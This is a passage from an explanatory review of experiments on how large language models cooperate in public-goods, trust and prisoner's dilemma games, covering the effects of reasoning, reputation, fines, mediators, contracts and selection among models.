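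The study's summary of this test makes reasoning look more harmful because it reports the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation the most. For Llama-3.3-70B, that was the trust game, where cooperation with 80 visible rounds was 7% with reasoning and 100% without it. In the public-goods game with 80 visible rounds, reasoning made no difference to the same model's cooperation.

High cooperation without reasoning isn't necessarily desirable. A model that contributes every time without seeing any history can't be reciprocating. It would probably keep contributing among free-riders, so the others would have no selfish reason to contribute.

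More recent models may free-ride whether they reason or not. In the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash free-rode almost every time even without reasoning. They suggest this could be because companies now train all their models on earlier models' reasoning. If so, turning reasoning off will no longer make a model cooperate.

### Do reputation and fines help?

Reputation helped less than repetition in an experiment by Tewolde and colleagues. When models met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done in the last three rounds, contributions to the public good reached only 17%. Contributions were 10% when the models also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.

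The additional information seems to have confused or distracted the models, although in theory it should help players recognise a justified refusal. People, too, often judge others by their actions alone.

The models also failed to reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, but they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

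A longer expected future did not help either. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. The theory predicts the opposite, since a reputation is more valuable when there are more rounds in which to use it. With the fuller records, cooperation showed no steady trend.

There is less evidence on fines. Teo let the Qwen 2.5 models pay to fine each other after seeing each other's contributions, an option that raises contributions among people in many places. According to Teo, the option had no effect among the models, whose punishment was antisocial, meaning it was aimed at contributors. But these models are small and old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would use fines.

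### Mediators and contracts

The two most successful mechanisms change what players can commit to. The first is a mediator, a third party that decides for any player who delegates the choice to it, following rules that all players know in advance.

Suppose that a mediator in the three-player game contributes for everyone if all three players delegate, and otherwise free-rides for those who did. A player then never loses by delegating. Each player starts with 1 point and earns 1.5 if everyone contributes or 1 if nobody does. If the other two delegate, she earns 1.5 by delegating too, but only 1 by free-riding, because the mediator then withholds the others' contributions. If someone else hasn't delegated, the mediator free-rides for her, which is what she would have done alone.

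The mediator works like a grim trigger that acts within a single round. It responds to a defector at the same moment as the defection, so the players don't need memory or patience, only trust that the mediator will follow its rules.

The second mechanism is a contract, in which players agree to pay each other depending on what they do. For example, each contributor might receive 0.3 points from each of the other two players. Someone who switches from free-riding to contributing then gives up 0.5 points but receives 0.6 in payments, so contributing is the best choice whatever the others do. If everyone contributes, the payments cancel out and each player earns 1.5 points.

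A contract can deter free-riding as a fine does, but the money goes to the other players instead of disappearing. It takes effect only if everyone accepts it. A player who refuses the contract can't expect to free-ride, because without it the others have no reason to contribute either.

#### What the models proposed

The models designed these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a contract, then voted for every proposal it approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and each player then decided whether to accept it, if it was a contract, or delegate to it, if it was a mediator.

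The models were good at writing contracts for the public-goods game. 94% of their proposals, if accepted, would have ensured that a player never lost by contributing. The models contributed 88% of the time with contracts, compared with 47% with mediators.

One reason for the gap is that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often designed mediators that didn't work in this game. Another is that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice, then chose partly at random to stay unpredictable. With a strict mediator, a single refusal stops everyone's contributions. If each of three players delegates 80% of the time, all three do so in only 51% of groups.

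Contracts can also leave some players worse off, even when total payoffs are high. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had free-ridden. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from equal cooperation. The exact amounts are uncertain because each combination of models played only three times.

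The comparison also favours mediators and contracts because the experimenters carried out every decision and payment perfectly and free of charge. Outside an experiment, someone would have to find out who contributed, collect the payments and cover the cost, whereas repetition needs no outside enforcer.

### What happens when the most successful models spread?

Users may replace models that earn little with models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues estimated the effect of this by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the shares of those with higher payoffs. They did this for every mechanism except reputation, because changing partners made the calculation impractical there.

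Selection removed the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, when there was no mechanism to support cooperation. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it instead removed the models that cooperated unreliably, and cooperation became almost universal. Repetition improved the most under selection, so the particular mixture of models accounted for much of its poor average performance in the public-goods game.

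Tewolde and colleagues used the results of games the models had already played and changed only how common each model was, so no model learned during this process. They also compared average payoffs across many groups, which can give a very different result from comparing players within one group.

Huynh and colleagues simulated populations of 6 and 30 agents, in which agents tended to copy those with higher payoffs. In the population of six, all agents played in the same group, and selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its groupmates. At a risk of 90%, groups reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% if all five models had been equally common.

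With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always gave exactly its equal share. To see why, suppose the risk is 90% and five Gemini agents give 20 units each, while one Qwen agent skips the last round and gives 18. The group misses the target by 2 units, so on average the Qwen agent keeps 2.2 units and each Gemini agent keeps 2.

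In a population of six, the Qwen agent does slightly better than everyone else, so others copy it. In a population of 30, the same agent lowers payoffs only in its own group. Each Gemini agent has a 17% chance of being in that group and otherwise keeps 20 units, so the Gemini agents average about 17 units. The Qwen agent, which skipped, gets only 2.2.

The switch happened in populations of only seven or eight agents, and it wasn't entirely robust. The winner could change when selection was weak or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won in both populations.

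Repetition would have the same problem if the whole population were a single group, because retaliation lowers everyone's payoff equally and so never removes a free-rider's early lead.
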